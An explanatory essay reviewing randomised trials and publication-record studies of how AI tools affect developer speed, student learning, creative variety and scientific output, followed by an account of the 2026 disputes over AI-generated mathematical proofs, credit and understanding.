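Researchers have run many experiments on the AI tools people already use, although they cannot run one on the arrival of strong AI. The most informative of these experiments are randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets the tool.

Records of how well people do with and without AI are a poor guide to its effects, because people choose whether to use it. Suppose a course has equal numbers of weak and strong students, who average 50 and 80 in the exam, and AI has no effect on anyone's score. If three quarters of the weak students use AI and only a quarter of the strong ones do, the users will average 57.5 and the others 72.5, so AI will appear to lower scores by 15 points. If a coin toss decides who uses it, both groups will contain about the same mix of students and average about 65. In a real experiment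 that assigned AI use this way, a gap too large to be luck would be an effect of AI.

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a 100-minute session in which twelve researchers worked with AI. No comparison group did the same work without AI, so the organisers could not separate the effects of AI from those of time pressure.

People in an AI trial know which group they are in, unlike patients in a blinded drug trial. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), access to AI may make people more motivated, and the effect of that motivation could be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

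### Measured speed and felt speed

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether AI speeds up expert programmers. They work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, in large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Chance then decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. Becker and colleagues defined the effect as

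*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

so −50% would mean that AI halves the time. The developers expected −24%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted −39% and −38%. The result was +19%, which means that AI made the developers slower. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it and felt like 80.

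The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from +2% to +39%. Random assignment balances groups only on average, and here the tasks with AI turned out slightly harder. Correcting for this with the developers' own forecasts of how long each task would take reduced the estimated slowdown from 34% to 19%.

Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, and Becker and colleagues say that AI could still save a lot of time on small or unfamiliar projects.

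Other trials did find gains. Sida Peng and colleagues reported in 2023 that programmers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues object that most programming is unlike this task, and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, describe gains in other occupations, including a trial in which consultants completed 12.2% more tasks with AI. Less experienced workers usually gained most. In Kenya, however, advice from GPT-4 improved results for more successful small-business owners and worsened results for less successful ones.

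METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial with newer tools from August 2025, using 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part before, AI now appeared to reduce the time tasks took by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took.

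METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If AI saves most of the time on half of a developer's tasks and none on the others, and the developer submits only the others, even a perfectly run trial will find no benefit. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but cannot say by how much.

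*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, is consistent with this. It estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially. Their expectations therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, even though the developers in the earlier trial were wrong about whether AI helped them at all. Surveys in which scientists say that AI saves them time need similar caution.

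### Trials with working scientists

In 2024, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams (*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, 2026). Each team had seven hours to reproduce published social science results from the original data and code, look for coding errors and suggest further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and in the rest ChatGPT led the work with minimal human supervision.

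The teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, compared with 91% for the AI-assisted teams and 37% for the AI-led teams. The difference between 94% and 91% could be due to chance. But the teams without AI found significantly more of the major coding errors, which matters more for science because a reproducible result can still come from faulty code.

Newer tools have done much better on a similar task. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a small randomised study in which five evaluators reproduced results from 20 papers, with or without an AI agent. The agents cut the time by more than half. The true saving was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit unfinished, while every session with AI finished in time.

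The evaluators also wrote the paper, so they may have been unusually good at using agents or keen to see them succeed. Still, the best agent reproduced every result in the team's 39-task benchmark without human help, so better technology probably explains much of the difference from 2024. Neither trial tested whether scientists lose skill by relying on AI, as van Rooij and Guest fear.

### Practising with AI and then working without it

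To find out whether people have learned anything, researchers have to test them without AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutor version, which drew on teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers. A control group practised without AI.

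| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with control | Exam without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower score |
| Tutor version | 127% more | No clear difference |

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the practice figures. Bastani and colleagues think that students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. The tutor version largely removed the harm but did not raise exam scores, despite the huge improvement on practice problems. Judged by the practice problems alone, both chatbots would have seemed excellent teachers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students who used AI were similarly too optimistic about how well they could learn.

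Shen and Tamkin, working at Anthropic and through its fellowship programme, found a similar loss among adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI scored 17% lower, a drop of about two grades. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 100 such trials. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The control group ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them unaided, which was probably useful practice.

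In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did so after explicit warnings, and the researchers moved to another recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings. If people in a control group secretly use AI, the two groups become more alike and the trial underestimates AI's effect.

The recordings of the AI group also revealed six ways of using the assistant:

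| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
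| Let it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The table suggests that people can use AI heavily and still learn, but participants were not randomly assigned to different ways of using it. Curious programmers may have asked more questions and might have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average score of two people.

### AI that explains and AI that does the work

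These two trials are among the less favourable results. For the November 2026 edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University drew on 1,686 papers about AI in education. Only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Most were randomised trials, and the rest used carefully chosen comparison groups.

Walker and colleagues found that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use has consistent effects. In one of the trials that found a loss in learning, 85 Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation with ChatGPT or with ordinary study materials. The ChatGPT users spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the other group, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. They may have learned less because they studied for less time.

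In a trial in Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Students worked with it in pairs towards goals the teacher set, and discussed the work as a class. Among 1,423 students, scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with normal lessons, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Google helped to run the trial. Because the trial tested Gemini and the other teaching methods together, the discussions and pair work may account for some of the gain.

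An ordinary chatbot can help too. In a trial with 211 American undergraduates, those who used AI to study an unfamiliar technical subject knew more about it than those who used traditional resources, both immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who mainly used AI to draft their essays wrote better ones while they had access to it, but lost the advantage when they had to write alone.

Many trials found no benefit. The largest trial of an AI tutor in the review involved 6,997 students at 20 American schools, who practised mathematics on a computer with or without AI hints and explanations. The AI slowed their practice and did not improve their overall results on a later test. AI did improve performance on one of the practised questions when the software required three correct answers in a row before a student could move on.

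A chatbot can give students the answer and still help them learn, though Bastani and colleagues' results might suggest otherwise. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation learned more than those who first got encouragement and hints. In another, with 122 students in Belgium and Spain, a chatbot that showed its reasoning step by step led to better performance than one that gave only the solution. Explaining the answer seems to matter more than delaying it, perhaps because students can learn from a worked example but not from a bare answer. Walker and colleagues caution that the studies differ in too many other ways to show which features are responsible for the results.

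Students don't reliably prefer the study method that works best. In a trial in England, 344 students aged 14 and 15 studied two texts by taking notes, using a chatbot or doing both. They preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least. People can judge their learning accurately, though, as in Shen and Tamkin's trial, where the programmers without AI learned more and reported learning more.

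### Better ideas that are more alike

AI can improve each person's work and still make a group's work less varied. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) tested this by asking native and non-native English speakers to invent metaphors. Some writers had no AI, some received ideas for metaphors from AI, and some invented their own metaphors and used AI only to help explain them.

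To measure variety, software converted each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Dong and Yakura then compared it with the average of all the other metaphors on the same topic. A higher score means that the metaphors are more alike:

| Writers | No AI | AI supplied ideas | AI refined the writers' own ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

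The increase in similarity when AI supplied ideas was very unlikely to be due to chance. When AI only refined the writers' ideas, the metaphors were about as varied as without AI, although the explanations became more uniform in style. Without AI, the non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than the native speakers, but this advantage almost disappeared when AI supplied the ideas.

An independent panel of 351 people, who did not know which writers had used AI, generally rated the metaphors higher when AI had supplied the ideas. A writer who wants a good rating therefore has a reason to ask AI for ideas, even though the group ends up with a narrower range of ideas.

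Researchers have found the same pattern in other creative tasks, sometimes more strongly. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people designed toys. Judges rated the ideas of ChatGPT users as more creative, but a later analysis found that 6% of those ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas from people who worked without ChatGPT.

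As with learning, the effect depends on what the AI does. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied after an AI system asked them questions. When it made suggestions instead, the range of ideas narrowed in one experiment but stayed wide in another.

These trials support one step in Messeri and Crockett's argument that AI could turn science into a monoculture. But a scientific hypothesis, unlike a metaphor, has to fit the evidence. To test the argument more directly, researchers could randomly assign scientists to develop hypotheses with or without AI, then compare the range of hypotheses and how many turn out to be true.

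### From short trials to the pursuit of strong AI

Most of these trials lasted from a few minutes to a few months. In an earlier edition of the Stanford review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) noted that much of the research measured only short-term outcomes, sometimes after a single 20-minute session. A programmer who learns little about Trio in half an hour might catch up within a week, or might keep relying on AI for years.

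A longer trial is under way with PhD students and junior economists. Half of them will receive an AI tool that gives feedback on their papers, while the others work as usual, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*. The trial runs until June 2028 and will count the papers they submit and publish. It should show whether the tool helps economists publish, but publishing more papers doesn't necessarily mean making more discoveries.

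Trials also go out of date quickly. The Turkish students used GPT-4 in 2023, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers used GPT-4o, both far behind today's models. Better models will probably save more time, as the two trials on reproducing research suggest. But these models may not protect skills any better, because an assistant that can do the whole job leaves its user less to practise. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of knowledge with agents, which need fewer questions from the user, but they did not test any.

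Access to a capable model also doesn't necessarily make people better at a task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks in mid-2025. Language models already did well on written biology tests, but novices with access to them were no more likely to complete the series than those with only the internet. Very few in either group succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit.

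All these experiments compare people who have an AI tool with people who have none or a different one, so they don't directly test the effects of pursuing strong AI. To blame that pursuit for the Turkish students' lower scores, we would have to show that similar chatbots would not have spread without it. There is some case for this, since OpenAI trained its models on a wide range of text because it wanted AGI. But companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to build programs that answer questions and write code. If the pursuit of strong AI did cause the losses in Turkey, it also helped cause the gains in Sierra Leone, where students learned with a model from another company trying to build AGI.

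Ending the pursuit of strong AI now would not take away the chatbots people already have. A school worried about its students' mathematics could do more by changing how they use AI, for example by making them explain each solution or sit regular exams without it.

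## What has happened to research as AI use has spread

Researchers have to study the published record to learn how AI affects a whole science over ten years, because a trial can show only smaller, short-term effects, such as what a tool does for a programmer in an afternoon. The record covers millions of scientists, but they chose for themselves whether to use AI, so those who did may already have differed from those who didn't.

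### More papers on a narrower range of subjects

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded computer science and mathematics in order to study scientists who use AI rather than those who invent it.

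There were too many papers for anyone to read, so the researchers trained a language model to identify AI-assisted work from a paper's title and abstract. Experts who had not seen the model's results then labelled 220 papers from each field. The model's F1 score was 0.875, where 1 means flagging every AI-assisted paper and no others. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Young scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't. But teams that used AI had fewer young scientists, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89. AI may therefore help young scientists who get onto a team but reduce how many can join one.

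To measure how widely papers range, Hao and colleagues had software place each one, based on its title and abstract, at a point with 768 coordinates, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. The researchers drew 1,000 AI-assisted papers at random from a field, worked out their average position *c*, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖

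Here *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. They repeated this 1,000 times, and did the same for papers without AI. The typical distance was 4.63% smaller for the AI-assisted papers. It was also smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields.

Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption shrinks the volume of topics scientists study by 4.63%, which goes beyond what they measured. The figure refers to a distance rather than a number of topics, and it compares AI-assisted papers with other papers rather than science before and after AI. Another AI paper on a popular subject doesn't narrow science as a whole unless AI has drawn people away from subjects they would otherwise have studied. AI-assisted papers may also lie closer together partly because their abstracts share terms such as "neural network".

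There is some reason to think that AI draws scientists away from questions with little data. Hao and colleagues found that scientists use AI most in areas with plenty of data, and that an area's popularity and funding made little difference. Because AI needs data, scientists who use it have a reason to choose questions that come with data. Hao and colleagues fear that questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are often scarce, will be neglected.

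Hao and colleagues also report 22% less "follow-on engagement", which measures citations among papers that cite the same earlier paper. If there are *n* such papers, they form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and engagement is the share of pairs in which one paper cites the other. Five papers form ten pairs, so two such citations would give an engagement of 20%. They think the lower figure shows scientists crowding around a few famous AI papers without building on each other's work, which leads to duplication.

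They also found that papers citing an AI-assisted paper cover 3.46% more ground than those citing an ordinary one. A cancer researcher and a plant biologist might both cite AlphaFold and have no reason to cite each other. Low engagement could therefore mean that a method proved useful in many different areas of research.

### Prolific scientists and AI users

The figures for papers and citations are even harder to interpret. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have ever published an AI-assisted paper. People who publish a lot have more chances to do so.

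Suppose half the scientists in a field publish 50 papers each and the other half publish five each. Suppose also that one paper in 100 uses AI, by chance, and that AI has no effect on anyone's output. A prolific scientist then has about a 39.5% chance of using AI at least once, compared with 4.9% for a less prolific one. The AI users will average 45 papers and the others 22.5, so AI will seem to double a scientist's output.

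Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers were similar, and the AI users still published more and received more citations. This makes it less likely that existing differences between scientists who adopt AI and those who don't explain the whole gap. But scientists with similar early careers can still differ in ambition, later funding or how many colleagues they work with, any of which could affect both their output and their interest in AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

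The study also covers a long period, and the methods Hao and colleagues found most often include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. A biologist who used one of these in 2005 was not using a product of attempts to build AGI. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns for the years since 2023, but they call that part of the analysis preliminary. Their study is therefore mostly about specialised tools and provides little evidence about how the pursuit of strong AI has affected science.

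### Polished writing and weaker papers

Language models are more closely connected with that pursuit. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv, which is strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv, which covers biology; and SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

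To detect the use of language models, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts that predated ChatGPT. The rewritten versions used some words more often and others less. The researchers counted an abstract from 2023 or later as AI-assisted if its word use resembled that of the rewritten versions, and they counted its authors as adopters from that month on. They then compared how the output of adopters and similar non-adopters changed.

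After researchers adopted AI, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN relative to non-adopters. The gains were largest for those who were probably writing in a second language. Output rose by 43.0% to 89.3% for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% for scholars with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This pattern makes sense if AI mainly saves time on writing.

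Comparing the same authors before and after adoption controls for lasting differences between people, such as talent, but not for timing. Someone who has just finished collecting data may post several papers in a year, and each gives the software another chance to detect a language model. Adoption will then appear to coincide with a productive period that would have happened anyway. The software also misses authors who heavily edit the model's text. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown causation.

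Their most worrying result is that AI-assisted papers with more complex writing were less likely to be accepted by a journal or conference, whereas the opposite held for papers written without AI. They scored complexity by the length of each paper's sentences and words, and counted acceptances up to June 2024. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, so the result doesn't depend on using publication as the measure of quality.

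Complex prose was never a good measure of scientific quality, but it gave hurried editors some indication, because careful writing took effort. Language models remove that effort, and Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will instead rely on an author's reputation or university, which would take away much of what scientists outside the English-speaking world have gained.

This supports the worry that reviewers will miss more errors as submissions increase, since it shows that they are losing complex writing as a shortcut for judging papers. It does not show how many papers are weak. If AI helped good and bad scientists equally, complex writing would stop being informative even though the average paper was as good as before. A rise in the number of papers also does not show a rise in discoveries, a gap that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

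### Two kinds of breadth

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that scientists who use language models read and cite more widely, which seems to contradict Hao and colleagues. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Afterwards, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3% more often than people who came from Google, and opened newer and less-cited papers. This comparison is stronger evidence than the one about output because Microsoft, not the scientists, chose when the chatbot was introduced, although some people may have switched to Bing to use it.

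Authors' own reference lists changed in the same direction. After adopting language models, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and slightly less famous. Some critics had expected the opposite, because the most famous papers appear most often in the literature used to train the models.

| | Hao and colleagues | Kusumegi and colleagues |
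|---|---|---|
| Years | 1980 to 2025 | 2018 to 2024 |
| Kind of AI | Mostly specialised methods for analysing data | Language models, mostly for writing |
| Fields | Six natural sciences | Natural sciences, mathematics, social sciences and others |
| Meaning of breadth | How far apart the papers' own subjects are | The type, age and fame of the works that authors read and cite |
| Result | AI-assisted papers are closer together | AI users' reading and references are more varied |

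Both can be right, because a thousand medical researchers could all train networks to recognise skin cancer in photographs while each cites more books and fewer famous papers than before. Varied reading might eventually lead them to more varied questions, but Kusumegi and colleagues did not test this.

Messeri and Crockett's fear of a scientific monoculture is mainly about which questions scientists ask, so Hao and colleagues' result is more directly relevant to it. A better test would follow the same scientists over time. If AI narrows science, scientists who adopt it should abandon questions with little data more often than similar colleagues who don't.

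### The mathematicians' objection

Neither study can show how many AI-assisted papers are correct. In mathematics, where computers can check proofs, AI had clearly solved important problems by the autumn of 2026, but many mathematicians were dismayed.

In September, soon after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for reaching understanding (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*). By October, more than 8,000 researchers had endorsed the letter, according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

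The signatories argue that mathematicians value a hard problem largely for the ideas people develop while working on it. Imaginary numbers, whose squares are negative, seemed useless to sixteenth-century mathematicians, but electrical engineers now depend on them. Universities and prize committees reward the person who solves the problem, because a solution is easier to recognise than a fruitful idea. An AI company can therefore win the reward without giving people any ideas they can use, and once the problem is solved, it no longer motivates anyone to look for them. The signatories also think that ideas from AI will not become part of mathematics unless people are willing to develop and teach them.

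The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that a solved problem loses its value. Mathematicians had known since 1896 roughly how the prime numbers thin out, but in 1949 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős caused a sensation with a proof that used only elementary methods. Selberg won a Fields Medal the next year. Mathematicians could also reward people who explain or simplify what AI has proved. But they would have to change their habits, because journals and hiring committees usually prefer a new theorem to a clearer proof of an old one.

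Concern about AI predated these results. In June a working group had issued the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which describes understanding, clarity and judgement as products of mathematics alongside its theorems. Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), calling theorems the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product.

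The European Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement by the society's executive committee, acknowledges a wide range of views among mathematicians, including within the committee. People who sign open letters are not a random sample of their profession, and mathematicians have careers to protect. These are reasons to examine their argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

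### The October release

Under pressure after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI helped set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On 29 September the group asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that nobody else can use. It warned of a two-tier system in which the companies' laboratories get ahead of everyone else and mathematicians become alienated from their own subject, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

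A week later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, all produced by such a model. The group had also wanted companies to release every prompt they gave their agents and the agents' reasoning. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that OpenAI summarised how the model reached its result in ten cases. The company said it had drawn on the group's advice in deciding how to publish. The group called the release the beginning of a process of human understanding, not its completion.

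Because the model's full reasoning is secret, mathematicians cannot study how it arrived at an idea, which may be more useful to them than the finished proof. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging how general the system is, as Marcus complained.

The Association for Human Mathematics, which had between 750 and just over 800 members at the time, responded two days after the release. Its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or publish mathematics written by AI. The association called the release a demonstration of power, rejected OpenAI's claim that it advances mathematics, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. It also warns that students are losing chances to develop the deep understanding mathematicians need, according to La Nación's *Más de 800 matemáticos cuestionan a OpenAI*.

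A correct answer to an old question advances mathematics, even if a poor explanation makes the advance smaller, so the association's claim that the release does not advance mathematics is hard to accept as it stands. The objection to how OpenAI published is stronger. By mid-October the company had revised 14 manuscripts, in addition to the three it withdrew, according to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?*. The agents worked quickly, but reading, correcting and explaining hundreds of papers took longer and fell largely to people who had not asked for them.

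Peter Woit of Columbia University, in the blog post *Slopocalypse* (2026), asks why OpenAI tried some 4,000 problems. He thinks a company that wanted to improve its model would have tried far fewer and worked on making the proofs readable. He suspects that OpenAI was collecting as many solved problems as possible to exploit a weakness in how mathematicians give credit. A more innocent explanation is that a large test measures a success rate more precisely. A rate of 9% has a margin of error of about one percentage point with 4,000 problems, and nearly six with 100. But outsiders would learn more from such a test if OpenAI had published its failures.

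OpenAI's work on unsolved mathematics problems is a more direct effect of the pursuit of strong AI than a scientist's use of a chatbot, whatever the motive. ČT24 reports that developers first tested models on school olympiad problems. When those became too easy, OpenAI assembled sets of unsolved problems, and testing on them produced the October results. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had both come to use mathematics to market their best models.

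### Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent several years developing ways to make solutions to the equations of fluid flow blow up under an outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to extend that work using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool. They had results for several related equations when OpenAI announced in September that its own model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

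OpenAI says it started using its model on the Millennium Prize problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them, according to Hindustan Times. Even a rumour of that kind is valuable, because it suggests that a problem is within reach and so worth the millions of dollars that OpenAI then spent on computing.

Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI had more than a rumour to go on, and has suggested that its model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies that it did. According to ČT24, he thinks mathematicians who use such models may unknowingly give the AI the information it needs to finish before them. He also accused OpenAI of pressing him not to credit Alpöge, who works for its main rival.

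The agents' prompts and reasoning would help show where the decisive idea came from. If it appeared in a prompt, a person supplied it. If it first appeared in an agent's reasoning, the model may have discovered it or learned it in training, so investigators would also need to know what the training data contained. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve credit either way, because they published the approach that led Buckmaster and Alpöge to choose a smooth outside force.

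A less dramatic case suggests that such disputes will be common. OpenAI had earlier released ten results, including one on soficity, a property of the algebraic structures called groups. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's press release seemed to ignore important progress already made in two recent papers by people. He thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in their paper, but that the company's publicity department wanted to sound as impressive as possible. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the results and would make small updates to the paper.

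Rivalry has also led people to publish before they were ready, and AI has added to the hurry. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers he and Alpöge released in September, saying that outside pressure had kept them from spending weeks making the AI-generated proofs readable. In November, within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted an unfinished 940-page attempt at the Riemann hypothesis a year earlier than planned. His colleague Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft about eight hours later, although an expert had been reading it for months.

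### Proofs that people have not yet digested

In *On hope* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes many commenters on his blog who insisted in June that AI had not solved Erdős's problem about distances or any other important problem. They also called him a shill for the AI companies. In November he made fun of their view in the title of another post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Bender, Gebru and two colleagues had called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021 to suggest that they string words together without understanding them. Many readers missed Aaronson's joke and scolded him for insulting the models.

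Aaronson has the stronger case in that argument, but the Fields medallists make a different complaint. They accept that AI solves problems but object that people learn too little from the solutions. Aaronson partly agrees with this objection, writing that 17 million lines of code will not satisfy mathematicians and that extracting the ideas will take years.

Mathematicians can still be certain that such a proof is correct, because a small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. A person still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one everybody cares about. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's mathematical library already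 contained a statement of it.

The check can also give readers false confidence. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result with both a written proof and a Lean proof. Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues showed in October that the two do not match, though they did not show that the theorem is false. Anyone who studies the written proof to learn why the equations blow up is therefore reading an argument that no computer has checked. Martínez-Zoroa, whose ideas underlie this line of work, told Mint that the 166-page paper was "a bit of a Frankenstein" and far from clear.

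Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, a Fields medallist, ranks new results by how well people have digested them. Torres reports that Tao applied this ranking to three results that appeared on 20 November. People could read the proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The readable version of the new Navier–Stokes proof was still incomplete, and the Riemann proof existed only as code.

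Alpöge first said that a written version of the Riemann proof would exceed 250,000 pages, but three days later he admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects mathematicians' reactions to the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about why something is true, and that this proof doesn't explain that at all. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, was more positive and thought the proof might rank among the greatest achievements in mathematics once people understood it.

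Radziwiłł's objection is especially strong here because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. Understanding AI notes that the conclusion surprised nobody, and quotes Tao's remark from March that such problems are prized partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If that is why the problem matters, most of its value lies in the proof rather than the answer. Certainty is still useful, because mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" and can now drop the condition.

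There are early signs of progress in understanding. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the 17 million lines soon shrank to 300,000, and to 76,000 with extreme compression. At one line a second for eight hours a day, reading 300,000 lines would take about ten days instead of more than a year and a half. A shorter proof has less clutter, though it is not always clearer. Zvi quotes Alpöge as expecting the argument to become much simpler.

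Tao is also trying to use AI to digest arguments. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invites people to use it to explore ways of ruling out Siegel zeroes, which are hypothetical exceptions to a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. The day before, he had posted a sketch of a proof that they do not exist. The challenge is meant to improve people's understanding of the arguments, not replace it.

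So human understanding has not kept up, but it has had very little time. An older case shows that a long delay can do little damage. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to go through nearly 2,000 cases. For decades nobody found a proof short enough to check by hand. The theorem remained slightly unsatisfying, but the study of maps and networks still flourished. However, that case involved only one theorem, while AI produced hundreds in a day.

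The more serious danger is that people will stop learning the skills they need to understand research. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Daniel Litt fears a world with no high-quality mathematical research, in which human expertise is "totally lost". Students usually learn research by solving modest open problems, which are the ones AI can solve most easily. A student could still work on a problem that AI has solved, as every student does with textbook exercises, but this would help them less in getting a job. Records could not show such a loss yet, because mathematicians take many years to train.

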